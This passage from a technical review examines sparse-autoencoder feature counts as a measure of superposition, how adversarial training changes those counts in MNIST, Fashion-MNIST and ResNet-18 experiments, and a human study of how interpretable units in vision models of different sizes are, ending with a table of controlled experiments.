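and the measure of superposition is $\psi = F/N$ for a layer of $N$ neurons. $H$ is the Shannon entropy, which is highest when the shares are equal. Four features with equal shares give $F = 4$. If one has 97% of the activation and the other three have 1% each, $F$ is only 1.18.

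The paper interprets $F$ as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, and any $\psi$ above 1 as superposition. But in the unequal example, a layer needs four dimensions to keep the four independent features completely separate, however rarely three of them appear. $F$ is better understood as a measure of how evenly a layer spreads its activity over the SAE's features. It does not measure the angles between the features' directions, which determine interference.

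The feature count from SAE activations works well as a relative measure in toy models. Bereska and colleagues trained 100 networks that compress 20 features into 5 neurons, and the count had a correlation of 0.94 with the reference value from the weights. The absolute count depends on the SAE's settings, and with a weak penalty on activity it kept growing as the dictionary grew. They therefore recommend comparing only networks measured in the same way.

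### Does adversarial training add or remove features?

Bereska and colleagues trained fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with 2, 3 or 10 classes, using PGD at perturbation budgets from 0 to 0.3. They also varied the width of networks with one hidden layer and of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training had opposite effects in different experiments.

- With two classes, the number of effective features rose to as much as twice its normal value. With ten, it fell by up to 60%. With three, it often rose at ε = 0.1 and fell at larger budgets.
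- Fashion-MNIST shifted the effect towards fewer features compared with MNIST.
- Networks with only 8 hidden neurons or filters lost features at every number of classes. Networks with 512 neurons or 64 filters gained them, even with ten classes.
- In the ResNet-18, the early layers lost up to half their features while the last two stages gained up to four times their normal number. The gain in the late stages disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide.

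A network with ample capacity for its task, because the model is large or the dataset is simple, adds features as a defence against adversarial examples, while a network with scarce capacity drops features.

The trends with width and difficulty are real in these data, but the regimes are loosely defined. The paper does not measure the ratio of task difficulty to capacity that supposedly separates them, so the only way to tell which regime a network is in is to see whether its count rises or falls. The ResNet-18 has some layers in each regime. Its overall increase mostly reflects the late layers, because the averages weight layers by their number of parameters and the last stage of a standard ResNet-18 has about three quarters of the parameters.

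The difference between Fashion-MNIST and MNIST is only just significant (p = 0.047), and the printed error margin of 0.156 is about a quarter of the value implied by the test statistic. The effects on CIFAR-10 look much larger than those on MNIST because the paper gives the change per unit of ε. A slope of 80, as in the widest ResNet, would mean 25 times as many features at ε = 0.3, but about 3.5 times as many at the usual CIFAR-10 budget, which fits the reported growth much better.

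Failed training could also explain part of the pattern. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, small MNIST networks always predicted the same class after PGD training. If the networks with 8 neurons or filters did this too, they would use fewer features because they had stopped distinguishing the digits, not because they had become robust. Reporting robust accuracy next to each feature count would show whether this happened.

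The scale of the activations could also affect how many SAE features are active. Doubling all activations multiplies the SAE's squared error by 4 but its activity penalty only by 2, which has the same effect as halving the penalty and so lets more features stay active. Gorton and Lewis standardised activations before training their SAEs to avoid such differences, but Bereska and colleagues describe no such step. If adversarial training enlarges the activations of wide networks, some of the extra features may be an artifact of that larger scale.

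### What follows for the superposition account

The results contradict the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition. They do not show that superposition is harmless, because a network with spare dimensions can add features without making them interfere.

The late layers of the ResNet-18, where adversarial training quadrupled the feature count $F$, had no superposition to remove. The SAE's dictionary has four times as many directions as the layer has neurons, so $F$ cannot exceed $4N$. A layer whose count quadruples must therefore have started at $N$ or below, where by the paper's definition there is no superposition. The ordinary network was presumably still vulnerable, so if superposition was responsible, it must have acted mainly in other layers. Adversarial training did reduce the count in the early layers, as Gorton and Lewis would expect.

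The toy networks of Gorton and Lewis had 100 features and only 20 dimensions, so they could not represent more features without more interference. Their finding that robust networks represent fewer features may therefore depend on the shortage of dimensions. In a wider network, counting features is not enough to test whether interference causes vulnerability. Bereska and colleagues leave the causal question open and propose constraining superposition through the architecture, then measuring robustness.

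### Are larger vision models harder to read?

A wide network might be easier to interpret if each feature can have its own neuron. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this with human participants. It compared nine models, from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. It used 84 randomly chosen units from each model, where a unit is usually one channel of a convolutional layer.

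Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that weakly activate it, then chose which of two new photographs activates it more. Someone who understands what the unit detects should choose correctly, while someone guessing would be right 50% of the time. The example images were either real photographs or synthetic pictures made by following the unit's gradient. Thirty people judged each unit, and more than 1,900 took part in total.

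When shown real photographs as examples, participants were right about 80% of the time for every model, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. Participants did slightly worse on the newest models, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, than on GoogLeNet. They did no better on models with more parameters or more training images.

Even the 80% overstates how well people understood the units. The two new photographs were those that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. When Zimmermann and colleagues replaced them with slightly less extreme ones, from the 99th percentile of activation, accuracy fell sharply for the two models they retested. With synthetic examples, it fell almost to chance.

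The study directly compares an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. Synthetic pictures were significantly more helpful for the robust network, which supports the older observation that its gradients look clearer. Photographs were still more helpful than synthetic pictures for both networks. The advantage of robust models may therefore come more from how well gradients can draw a unit's preferred pattern than from how simple that pattern is.

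Scale might still help in ways this test would miss. The test examines single units, so it cannot detect features that a larger network spreads across many neurons and that an SAE might recover, and it cannot show how units combine into circuits. Even the smallest model is a full ImageNet classifier, so the study does not compare large models with MNIST networks whose weights a person can read directly.

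### Fewer parts, but more crowded ones

A small network is easier to study completely. A fully connected MNIST network with 8 hidden neurons has few enough first-layer weight patterns for a person to look at them all as pictures, and it has about 6,400 parameters, compared with about 407,000 for a network with 512 hidden neurons. But the 8-neuron network has to distinguish ten digits using eight dimensions, so some class directions must overlap, which makes each neuron harder to describe.

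How serious this is depends on the data. Elhage and colleagues showed in toy models that superposition helps a network only when features are rarely present together. Bereska and colleagues gradually reduced the number of dimensions in small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences. $\psi$ rose to 1 but no higher, and then the networks started to fail at the task. The researchers think this is because such tasks use most of their features on every input. Narrowing a network can therefore make it less capable without making its features more entangled.

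A neuron can also respond to several things in a network without superposition. Bereska and colleagues trained small networks with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Dropout reduced the number of effective features by up to half, most sharply in narrow networks. They propose that a network protects each feature by copying it across several neurons, which leaves room for fewer features but still mixes them within a neuron. A low feature count therefore doesn't guarantee that single neurons will be easy to interpret.

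A complete analysis would probably work best on a network that is small in absolute terms but wide for its task, and on a task with few features. A narrow network trained on ImageNet would be a poor choice even if it had few enough parameters to list.

### Which experiments change one thing at a time?

Only a few studies separate these factors, and most of them change something else as well.

| What changes | Experiment | Result | What else changes |
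|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the whole network | Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | Small networks collapse under PGD training, large ones become robust | Number of parameters |
| Width of the whole network | Bereska and colleagues, ResNet-18 | Adversarial training adds more features in wider networks | Number of parameters |
| Width of the last layer only | Stevinson and colleagues, transformers | Attacks succeed about equally often | Clean accuracy, in the narrowest networks |
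| Number of class labels | Li, Pan and colleagues, ResNet-18 | More detailed labels give more robustness | Very little, since the images are the same |
| Number of classes | Bereska and colleagues, MNIST | Features are gained with two classes and lost with ten | Probably the images and the distance between classes |
| Difficulty of the pictures | Bereska and colleagues, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | Harder pictures shift the effect towards losing features | Distance between classes |
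| Number of training images | Bartoldson and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | More images lower the loss under attack, with diminishing returns | Length of training |
| Adversarial training | Zimmermann and colleagues, ResNet-50 | Synthetic pictures explain units better | Many internal properties |

Width and the number of parameters are hard to separate because widening a layer adds weights. One solution is to widen a network while fixing some of its weights at zero. Another is to compare deep, narrow networks with shallow, wide ones with the same number of parameters, but that changes the depth.

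Input dimension is missing from the table, although it is the largest difference between MNIST and ImageNet. One could test its effect by training the same architecture on the same photographs at several resolutions, but the result would depend on how one adjusts the perturbation budget. For example, if each pixel becomes four identical copies, an equivalent attack needs the same ℓ∞ budget but twice the ℓ2 budget. With a fixed ℓ2 budget, a classifier could therefore look more robust on the enlarged images even if it computes the same function of the picture.
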